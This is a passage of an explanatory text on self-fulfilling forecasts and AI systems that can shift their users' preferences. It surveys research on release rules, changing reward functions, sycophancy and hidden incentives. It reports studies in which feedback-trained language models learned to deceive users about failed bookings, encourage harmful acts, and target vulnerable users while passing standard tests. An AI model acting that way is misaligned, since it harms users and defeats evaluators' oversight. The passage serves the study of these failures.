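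*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the items before it, learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside. The records don't include what the expert knew. Since the opened box always contained the prize, the model correctly predicts that the expert will find it.

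Now suppose the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice as if the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½)/(1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is now certain of finding the prize, and it would have been just as certain after picking box 2. The error comes from the factors 1 and 0, which are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 in each case and don't apply to a random choice. Without them, the probability stays at its original value, so P(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box, but not from its own choice.

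The same error can make a false forecast look correct. Suppose that half of all banks are sound and fail with probability 0.1, the other half are unsound and fail with probability 0.9, and forecasts have no effect on them. An analyst reads each bank's accounts and forecasts 0.1 or 0.9 accordingly. A model learns from the analyst's forecasts and the outcomes, but has no access to the accounts. If it treats its own forecast for a new bank as evidence about that bank, 0.1 and 0.9 both look correct, because banks failed at those rates after the analyst's forecasts. The best estimate without the accounts is 0.5. The model would calculate an expected Brier loss of 0.09 for releasing 0.9, but its loss would average 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5.

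Ortega and colleagues warn that a system makes the same mistake if it picks an action based on which actions accompanied the desired result in its data. A model that looked for forecasts that had scored well would find the analyst's and copy their confidence without having the knowledge behind them.

The records alone can't show which calculation is right. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the game's records would look the same, but the model's certainty would be justified. A 90% failure rate after forecasts of 0.9 could likewise mean that the analyst was well informed or that the forecasts caused bank runs. A forecaster who releases 0.9 does no harm in the first case and probably ruins the bank in the second. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the causal structure, which could come from experiments that vary the forecast at random. The two calculations agree only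 if the forecaster can see everything that influenced both the analyst's forecasts and the outcomes.

### Several correct forecasts

Suppose the forecaster avoids this error and knows exactly how depositors will respond. If it forecasts that a bank will fail with probability p, let the resulting probability of failure be

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Setting f(p) = p gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the correct forecasts are 0, 1/2 and 1. The bank is certain to survive after a forecast of 0 and certain to fail after a forecast of 1, so both forecasts have an expected Brier loss of 0, the best possible. The forecast of 1/2 is equally correct but has an expected loss of 0.25.

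Accuracy therefore rules out 1/2 but doesn't determine whether the bank should survive. Changing to the logarithmic score doesn't help, because the response function is symmetric: f(1 − p) = 1 − f(p). Any score that treats failure and survival alike therefore gives p and 1 − p the same expected value.

The choice then depends on something other than accuracy. It may depend on where the forecaster starts, as it did when the newspaper retrained its bank forecast. Suppose a forecaster repeatedly replaces its guess with the probability that would result from releasing it. Its guess moves towards 0 if it starts at 0.4, and towards 1 if it starts at 0.6. If the forecaster instead tossed a coin to choose between 0 and 1, the bank would fail half the time.

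Oesterheld and colleagues write that a very capable AI forecaster would ideally not consider how to influence the world at all, but that if it does, it should choose good fixed points over bad ones when good ones exist. The principal could build this preference into the score by adding 1 to the Brier score whenever the bank survives, similar to the earlier bonus for successful actions. The rule would still be strictly proper, because a forecaster who can't affect the bank can't affect the bonus. A forecast of 0 would now score 1, and a forecast of 1 would score 0.

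But the bonus can make the forecaster less honest about other banks. If another bank's response function is f(p) = 0.3p + 0.35, the only correct forecast is 0.5. The ordinary Brier score rewards that forecast. With the bonus, the forecaster gets its best score by announcing 0.125, and the bank then fails with probability 0.39. The principal would lose less accuracy by using the preference only to choose among correct forecasts.

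### No correct forecast

That solution requires at least one correct forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts a man named Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see its predictions. When he sees one, he tries to make it wrong by doing the action if its predicted probability is below 50% and not doing it otherwise. According to the essay, there is a tension between Bob's freedom to choose and the idea that enough information would always allow an accurate prediction.

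The machine may still correctly predict what Bob would do after seeing each possible forecast. The difficulty is in choosing which forecast to show him, because none of them matches what he would do after seeing it.

One option is to release the forecast with the smallest remaining error, |f(p) − p|. For Bob, that forecast is 0.5. He will then certainly not act, so the error is 0.5. If the forecast were 0.499, he would certainly act, and the error would be 0.501. A difference of 0.001 in the error therefore determines whether Bob acts.

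This option can also select a bad outcome only because it allows a more accurate forecast. In Boeken and colleagues' intervention example, policy makers cut an event's probability from 0.8 to 0.25 if the forecast is above 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is wrong by 0.3 and one of 0.51 by 0.26, so the forecaster releases a number just above 0.5 and the policy makers intervene. If the probability without intervention were 0.6 instead, a forecast of 0.5 would be wrong by only 0.1, so the forecaster would release it and nobody would intervene, even though intervening would still reduce the probability to 0.25.

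### Two arguments against choosing by accuracy

Armstrong (2019), in *Predicting perverse donors*, argues that a forecast that is correct once people know it can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome. His example is a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and could give up to £2,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction, down to a minimum of £0. The only correct prediction is £0, so the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead gave £1 more than predicted, up to the maximum, the only correct prediction would be £2,000,000.

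The original cheque could have been for any amount without affecting either result, and the donor could change the prediction by a penny instead of a pound. The argument is that selecting forecasts for accuracy means selecting them by how people react to them, and that even a tiny reaction can make the outcome very different from what it would have been without a forecast. Accepting any prediction within £1 of the truth doesn't help, because every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 would then qualify.

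The example only works if accuracy is the sole criterion. A prediction of £1,000,000 is wrong by £1, so even a slight preference for staying near the original amount would outweigh the gain in accuracy. If the charity lost a hundredth of a penny for each pound between its prediction and £1,000,000, it would lose £100 by predicting £0 and £1 by predicting £1,000,000. However, the forecaster would need to know what would have happened without a forecast, and the principal would need to want something close to that.

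Armstrong concedes that such donors are unlikely and that most forecasts change behaviour only a little. He is more concerned about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that earns $100,000 a year asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If the system predicts zero, the owner may assume disaster is coming and close the company. If it predicts $10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it. Either forecast could come true because the owner acted on it. A very capable system might even find a number that encodes instructions.

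Whether a system would release such a forecast depends on how accurate the forecast would be compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the system could find it. A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that a simple predictor wouldn't find any, because its training data contain no examples. Armstrong replies that the predictor could learn gradually, since even ordinary forecasts change behaviour slightly and it could learn which ones tend to come true.

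Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion without a perverse donor. A company is building a machine to answer everyone's questions about the future. An intern points out that if everybody uses it, its answers will shape events. Different answers could then each be correct and lead to different futures, so honesty alone doesn't determine which one the machine should give. The head of the company suggests choosing at random, but the intern objects that the fate of nations might depend on the choice and wants the machine to have human values. The head refuses, because nobody would trust a machine with built-in values, and decides that the machine will give the answer with the smallest expected error.

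That rule is not neutral either, because it favours predictable futures even when only one forecast is correct, as in the school example. The intern's first premise holds only if many people trust the forecaster, and the second fails if people respond so weakly to the forecast that only one forecast is correct.

The story also assumes that the machine models the effects of its own answers. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubts that it would by default, because the prediction isn't available to the machine while it is still being computed, and the machine may model itself as just another object in the world. A commenter replies that training the machine on outcomes its predictions had affected would favour versions that found self-fulfilling answers, but agrees that this probably wouldn't happen if the developers trained it on data it couldn't affect and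 then stopped training.

Demski adds that a self-fulfilling pattern can develop even if the machine never searches for one. If someone often does what the machine predicts, their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its next predictions reinforce them.

In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell considers what could go wrong if the machine had only a rough model of itself. A commenter on the first post had described such a case, which also applies to the bank example. Suppose the machine believes that a certain forecaster always gives the self-fulfilling forecast that makes the bank fail, but doesn't realise that it is that forecaster. To predict the bank's fate, it works out what the forecaster will predict. It concludes that the forecaster will predict 1, so it predicts 1 itself, which makes its belief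 about the forecaster true.

### Separating the prediction from its release

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the work between two components. The Predictor gives the probability Q(y | x) that a statement y is true in a context x. Its developers train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it for the effects of its answers. The Scaffold is ordinary code that decides what to release.

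The Predictor must be able to estimate what would happen if the Scaffold released a given number. It has to treat the release as an intervention, in the sense used by Ortega and colleagues, so that a different hypothetical release changes its estimates of the future but not of the past. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching this with examples of interventions, including small artificial situations in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts.

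Each of these questions has a single answer, so the Predictor doesn't need to search for a fixed point. That problem arises only when the Scaffold chooses a number q to release. The number should satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

which means that the Predictor would still give the probability q after taking the release into account. In the bank example, this is the condition f(p) = p, with the Predictor's estimate of depositors' reactions in place of the true f.

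If several numbers satisfy the condition, the Scaffold chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, it may choose the number least likely to lead to some harm. If no number satisfies the condition, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

Before releasing an answer q, the Scaffold also compares releasing it with releasing nothing. The designers specify a harmful event H and a threshold α. The Predictor estimates the probability of H in each case. The Scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), and withholds q if releasing it would raise the log-odds by α or more.

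Suppose H is the bank's failure, which would have probability 0.2 if the Scaffold stayed silent, and α is 0.5. Bengio and colleagues keep probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the log-odds stay finite. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, the three correct forecasts compare as follows.

| Release | Estimated probability of failure | Log-odds | Rise over silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
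| Nothing | 0.2 | −1.39 | – | – |
| 0 | 0.001 | −6.91 | None | Release |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.39 | Withhold |
| 1 | 0.999 | 6.91 | 8.29 | Withhold |

The Scaffold releases the forecast that the bank will survive (in practice, a probability of failure just above 0), and the bank survives. With this threshold, the Scaffold would release a forecast only if doing so left the probability of failure below about 0.29.

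The test can also block a correct answer when there is no better one. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain account by the organisation where Bengio and several of his co-authors work, gives the example of a user asking whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75.

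The paper isn't consistent about which number the Scaffold tests. Its definition of harm uses a number that at least approximately satisfies the consistency condition, but the formal release rule that its safety theorem relies on uses Q(y | x), the Predictor's estimate when it assumes nothing about what the Scaffold releases. Suppose this estimate is 0.2 for the bank. Releasing 0.2 would lower the probability of failure to 0.104, so 0.2 would pass the harm test, but the forecast would be almost twice the resulting risk.

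### Objections to the release rule

The obvious objection is that choosing the forecast under which the bank survives expresses a preference about consequences, which the design was meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues accept that the release rule is deliberately sensitive to consequences, but reply that the preference is in the Scaffold, where people can read and audit it, and not in the Predictor. This is better than having the preference hidden in a scoring rule or a search procedure. Everyone could see which values Demski's fictional company had chosen, though the company would still have to defend them.

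The designers must still define harm. If H is the bank's failure, the Scaffold will support even an insolvent bank that ought to close, but if H is a large loss to taxpayers, it might favour an early failure. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and leave it open. They concede that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. They think the definition needn't be perfect here because it affects only the release rule, not the Predictor's training. This argument is more convincing if the rule only blocks answers. If the rule also picks the candidate with the lowest estimated harm, it tends to favour candidates whose harm the Predictor has underestimated.

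Silence can also do harm. The test can account for this because it compares each release with the predicted effects of saying nothing. A flood warning that saves lives lowers the probability of deaths, so it passes. But when silence is dangerous, a release can pass the test and still be unsafe. Suppose depositors take silence as a bad sign, so the bank fails with probability 0.6 if the Scaffold releases nothing. With α at 0.5, the Scaffold could then release a forecast that raised this to 0.7. The test also covers only the harm that the designers named, so the Scaffold might withhold the flood warning if H were a traffic accident during the evacuation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes silence is the cautious option. Where it isn't, they say, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a system that takes actions needs a safe default action.

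Many releases that are each acceptable can also add up to a large risk. If ten releases each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.4, each would pass, but together they could raise its probability from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit on the risk from the whole series of releases. They say designers must check or assume that the system meets this limit, and suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the releases.

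The Predictor also produces the estimate of harm used to check its answers. If it wrongly predicts that depositors will ignore a forecast of failure, the Scaffold will release the forecast and cause the run. Bengio and colleagues reply that a serious harm would usually require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the possible predictors with a given training loss would do this, and that nothing in training specifically favours those few. They give the example of a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the Predictor missed the danger at 100 points in each conversation. If each miss had a 1% chance and the misses were independent, the chance of all 10,000 misses would be 10^−20,000.

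They do not claim that real errors are independent, and a single false belief about how people react could produce thousands of similar errors. Their argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause. The bank run may be such a harm, since one prominent forecast alone could start it.

They also want the Predictor to support its answers with explicit statements that people can inspect, though they accept that it might have knowledge it can't put into words. Nobody can directly compute how rare dangerous predictors are, but researchers could search for them among trained models with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, though finding none wouldn't establish it.

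## Outputs that change the standard by which they are judged

In the cases so far, the output changed an event, but the rule for scoring the output stayed the same. When the user asked an assistant for help choosing a job, the answer changed the rule, because it shifted the user's priority from a higher salary to more free time. Someone who knew exactly how the answer would affect this user would still have to decide which of the two priorities to judge it by.

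### Reward functions that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cases where a system's actions can change the reward function used to judge them. The standard version has one fixed reward function, R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and reaching state s′. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the person evaluates the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each new combination of state and cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

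Carroll and colleagues give each cognitive state θ its own reward function, R_θ, which can evaluate every step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state. The notation can therefore express people's views about how others should treat them when they are in another frame of mind. For example, someone may object now to being manipulated next year, even knowing that they would enjoy it at the time. It might seem simpler to treat θ as one more part of the state and use a single reward function that depends on it, but Carroll and colleagues reply that this would not settle which θ should be used to evaluate which step.

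A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by the standard of every cognitive state the person could reach. The designers then have to decide which state's standard counts at each step.

### Initial, current and final standards

Suppose the assistant helps the job-seeker for three weeks (the numbers are invented). If it leaves the user's priorities alone, it finds fairly well-paid jobs that the user rates at 5 a week, or 15 in total. It could instead spend the first week promoting the value of free time. That week is worth 0 because it produces no jobs. In the other two weeks, the assistant finds undemanding, badly paid jobs, which are plentiful. The user now rates these at 8 a week, but would have rated them at only 1 a week by their original priorities.

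| Standard | Leave the user alone | Persuade the user | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: every week judged by the original priorities | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Leave alone |
| Current: each week judged by the priorities held that week | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 8 + 8 = 16 | Persuade |
| Final: every week judged by the priorities held at the end | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 16 or more | Persuade |

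Under the final standard, persuasion earns 16 if the user still considers the first week worthless, and more if the user has become glad of the conversation. (Carroll and colleagues call the current standard "real-time reward".)

Persuasion wins by one point under the current standard, but the comparison uses ratings from two different frames of mind. If the new outlook had only raised the user's ratings by 10%, each 8 would equal about 7.3 on the old scale, and persuasion would lose 14.5 to 15. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute whether the ratings of a person's earlier and later selves can be compared at all. Letting each self state how strongly it feels would not solve this, because the earlier self could exaggerate its objection to block the change and the later self could exaggerate its approval.

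The current standard favours persuasion more as the period gets longer. Over n weeks, leaving the user alone earns 5n and persuading earns 8(n − 1), so persuading earns less over two weeks (8 against 10) but more over ten (72 against 50). Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change between them. They prove that if the long-run average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, every optimal policy over a long enough period will influence the person.

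Shortening the period over which a system is optimised removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, a recommender system optimised for the next click will serve clickbait, which gets a reader's attention at once but erodes their trust later. Optimising over a longer period may prevent this.

The final standard rewards influence even more readily, because it also applies to what happened before the change. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now values a step without them at 10 and a step with them at −100, but as a believer he would value seeing them at 100. Under the current standard, converting him increases the total reward only over three steps or more, because later rewards must make up for the initial −100. Under the final standard, it increases the total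 even over one step, because his values as a believer also apply to the exposure that converted him.

The initial standard protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, it rewards the system for continuing to show him conspiracy theories and for persuading him again if he ever has doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, since he might ask for the same thing each time.

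The initial standard can also drive people away from their original outlook. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to write poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

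Carroll and colleagues match the three standards, with some simplification, to existing training methods. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks use something like the current standard, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's finished answers, and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. This is closer to the final standard, because people judge an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Developers who learn a person's reward function once and then optimise for it over long conversations use the initial standard.

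### Objectives that forbid too much

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One covers only the next step, so it has the problem with clickbait. Another relies on a single cognitive state that the designers consider right, which leaves the hard decision to them. A third uses the standards the person would probably have held if the system had done nothing. This allows for natural changes of mind, but it still pushes the would-be poet into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition.

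Two further objectives restrict influence directly. One maximises reward under the current standard but allows only policies under which the person's outlook develops exactly as it would have without the system. Under this objective, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples.

The other, called ParetoUD, permits influence only if it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could reach. Among such policies, it selects one that no other can improve on by one standard without doing worse by another. This is still very restrictive. If persuading the job-seeker were worth 24 by the new priorities and 14 by the old, ParetoUD would forbid it, because doing nothing is worth 15 by the old priorities.

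ParetoUD can also reject an output because it conflicts with an outlook that only manipulation could produce. A system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so ParetoUD counts the standard he would then hold, even if nobody ever shows him a conspiracy theory. That standard could block a debunking article that he would welcome today.

Designers must also define what doing nothing means. A news feed has to show its readers something, and whatever it shows may influence them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is impractically cautious, and that there may be no general definition of optimal behaviour when preferences change.

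### When a change is welcome

The main argument for the initial standard is that the person held it before the system could influence them, so the system can't have created it to get a better score. People also make requests to bind their later selves. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a woman named Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Under the initial standard the assistant should refuse, even though this overrides what she wants now.

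The argument for judging outputs by a person's later standard is that people learn. Carroll and colleagues describe a man named Charlie who consults a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that optimised his initial standard might encourage these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They note that influencing users may be the main reason to build educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

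The numbers in the job example could also describe a music teacher who persuades a reluctant pupil to learn the violin. The first term is tedious and worth 0. The pupil then enjoys two terms of playing, worth 8 each, which would have been worth only 1 each by the pupil's original preferences. Many people would approve of the teacher and object to the assistant, although the rewards are identical.

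Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's conspiracy example with a case whose states, actions and rewards have the same structure. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but once she has energy she rates it at 100 and wishes the trainer would always nudge her. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, no rule based only on this structure can give the right answer in both cases.

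The difference must therefore lie in something the model leaves out. This may be how the change happened, including whether the information was accurate and whether the person was free to refuse, or what the person thought about being changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions evaluate actions and outcomes but can't directly evaluate a move from one reward function to another. An adult who enrols in a music course wants their taste to develop, and an initial standard that included this wish would score the lessons highly. That would explain influence people seek out, but not a child's compulsory schooling or a patient like Charlie.

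A person's later approval is also weak evidence when the influence would have produced it in any case. Bob the believer would be as grateful as the violin pupil. Approval would be more convincing if it remained after the person learned how the change came about. The job-seeker might feel differently after learning that the assistant had praised free time because jobs offering it were easier to find.

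### Training on users' ratings

A system can get better ratings by giving people what they already like or by changing what they like. Only the second changes the standard, but a developer who sees only rising ratings can't tell which has happened. Most of the available evidence concerns sycophancy, language models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, and much of it shows models pleasing people rather than changing what they like.

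Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the incentive in simulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of training on these ratings, the updated model produced the answers for the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings.

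| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Encourage drug use, theft or violence that already tempted the user | The user wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | Agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme | The user wanted agreement |
| Booking | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or discourage the trip | The user didn't see the failure or had doubts about going |
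| Advice | Leave out the risks of a harmful act the user was unsure about | The user tried it, enjoyed it and rated later answers higher |

In the therapy and political settings, the model told users what they already wanted to hear, so their standard didn't change. A false report of a successful booking didn't change it either, because the user still wanted a ticket and didn't know the booking had failed. The advice setting comes closest to changing how users judge, because the model's advice altered their later experience, which in turn altered their later ratings. But Williams and colleagues built this reaction into the simulated users and call the set-up unrealistic. The result shows that a model can learn through training to raise its ratings this way when users react as the simulated ones did, but not how often real users would.

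In a version of the therapy setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions. It gave them harmful encouragement while behaving acceptably with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Adding safety examples reduced the behaviour only a little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false reports of success, but training still rewarded changing what users wanted. The model learned instead to talk users out of their trips, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

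Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. But all of this behaviour occurred in conversations of one or two exchanges, and training over periods of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harm. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about gradual changes in a user's preferences.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a similar training signal contributed to sycophancy in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts,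 fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial of the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and decided to go ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to those checks and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial results are favourable.

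The trial partly repeated the weakness of the training signal. Both used ratings from people who had just read the answers, so neither would reliably penalise an answer that people liked but that served them badly. OpenAI admitted in its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also said that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. But tailoring answers to each person's taste wouldn't prevent sycophancy, because people who liked flattery would get more of it.

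OpenAI's account is evidence that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, but not that the update changed what users liked. The account doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

### How flattering answers affect people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested the effects of sycophantic AI on people. They first found that 11 leading models, on average, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 disputes where a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

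Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants, randomly giving each participant affirming or disapproving answers. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The table gives the average rating after affirming answers minus the average after disapproving ones.

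| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a significant difference to these effects. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI system had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

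Participants rated the affirming answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source of these answers more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. A developer who optimised for these ratings would train a model to give answers that leave people more certain of themselves and less willing to apologise.

The experiments did change people's beliefs about their own conduct, which Carroll and colleagues would include in θ. This may have raised the ratings, since someone who has become convinced that they were right will find an affirming answer more accurate. But people may also have given higher ratings because they already liked being affirmed. To separate these explanations, researchers could give one group affirming answers and another disapproving ones, then ask both groups to rate the same new replies. If the first group rated flattery more highly, the earlier answers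 would have changed its standard. Cheng and colleagues compared ratings of different answers after one interaction, so their results don't show whether a taste for flattery grows with exposure.

There was also no neutral group, because participants often read neutral replies as implicit approval, so the differences in the table could come from affirmation making people more certain, disapproval making them less certain, or both. Willingness to return was a stated intention, and all the participants lived in the United States.

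### When taste and training data change together

Over a longer period, people's choices shape the next model and its outputs shape their tastes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add changing tastes to the kind of repeated retraining described earlier. In each round, a model generates several candidates and the user picks one, usually one close to their taste. Developers train the next model on these picks, sometimes mixed with fixed reference data such as real photographs. The user's taste then moves towards the new model's average output:

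new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average output.

The number β, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly taste adapts.

Suppose 60% of a music generator's songs are jazz and 40% are folk, and its users like both equally. If their taste never changes, they pick jazz 60% of the time and its share stays the same. If β is 0.5, their taste moves halfway towards the supply in each round, so they begin to favour jazz slightly and pick more of it, and the next model produces more. When they choose from many candidates and their taste has a moderate effect on their choices (τ = 2 in Wei and colleagues' notation), the share of jazz in successive rounds is 60, 65, 73, 84, 94 and 98%, and the users end up strongly preferring jazz.

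Wei and colleagues prove that when developers train only on users' picks, any output can take over in this way if it starts with a large enough advantage in both supply and taste. If the training data also includes enough reference data, the model and the users' taste instead approach one endpoint, wherever they started. If three quarters of the music generator's training data came from a set with equal amounts of jazz and folk, the share of jazz would fall to about 50.5% after three rounds.

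The proof requires a lot of reference data. Even if users chose almost at random, their picks could make up no more than a sixth of the training data. At the setting used in the main experiments (τ = 5), the limit is less than one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues note that this is a worst-case condition, and their simulations stayed balanced with far more picked data than it allows.

In those simulations, an image generator trained each round on 5,000 images that a program chose according to a numerical taste. When the initial taste was entirely for aeroplanes and there was no reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the initial taste was for cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. With 90% reference data, all ten types of image stayed near their original shares in both cases.

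These runs mostly show training amplifying an existing taste. The simulated users wanted only aeroplanes or only cats from the start, and with β at 0.01 their taste adapted slowly. Changing β altered the speed of the drift, but one type of image still took over. In the theory, as in the music example, a model can create a preference, but Wei and colleagues assume the rule for how taste changes rather than measuring it in people. As evidence that such changes happen, they cite earlier research in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions.

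Someone still has to choose a standard when reference data is used. The data determines the endpoint, so the people who select it help to decide what users will come to like. Wei and colleagues propose using reference data to influence users' preferences in this way. In one run, they chose reference data to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. All four were above that level after 20 rounds, although the simulated users had initially wanted only aeroplanes.

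## Training without rewards for downstream effects

Some simulated chatbots learned to flatter and mislead their users because training rewarded answers for how users reacted to them. Developers can try to remove such rewards instead of deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. This requires finding every point in training where an output's effects can improve its score.

### Which processes reward an effect

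Suppose the school that announces its pupils' chance of passing an exam has two trained versions of a forecasting model, one that outputs 0.7 and one that outputs 0.8. As before, announcing a forecast of p makes the true pass rate 0.3p + 0.49.

If the school compares the versions on a fixed dataset of past results with a 70% pass rate, their expected Brier losses are 0.21 and 0.22, so it keeps the version that correctly forecasts 0.7. The results were recorded before either version made a forecast, so neither could lower its loss by changing them.

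Now suppose a district tries each version in half of its schools and keeps the one with the lower loss. Announcing 0.8 raises the pass rate to 0.73 and gives a loss of 0.202. Announcing 0.7 still gives a loss of 0.21, so the district keeps the version that announces 0.8. It has selected the version that made the results more predictable, although nobody trained either version to influence pupils.

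On-policy feedback is a training signal computed from what happened after the model's own outputs were used. Training on this signal repeatedly compares how different outputs scored. For example, a reinforcement learning system might announce 0.7 on some occasions and 0.8 on others, and training would make whichever announcement scored higher more likely.

This incentive arises when the training signal credits an output with an outcome it helped produce. Data from deployment don't always create it. When the school retrains on the results that followed its last forecast, it treats those results as given, so retraining leads back to 0.7.

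Hudson lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if its developers never deliberately train it to. The model may search through possible predictions and choose the one with the highest expected score. Something other than gradient descent, such as economic competition, may select among models. A model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it can affect outcomes. Developers may build powerful models by a method that doesn't use gradients.

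### How selection can expose a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated the effect of selection in small experiments. In the paper, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is hidden if the learner still wouldn't learn that behaviour more often than by chance, however much capacity and training it had. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the loss stays the same.

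In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict 0 for both. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is 0 at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average loss of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises the expected loss on it from 1 to about 1.25 but removes the loss on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

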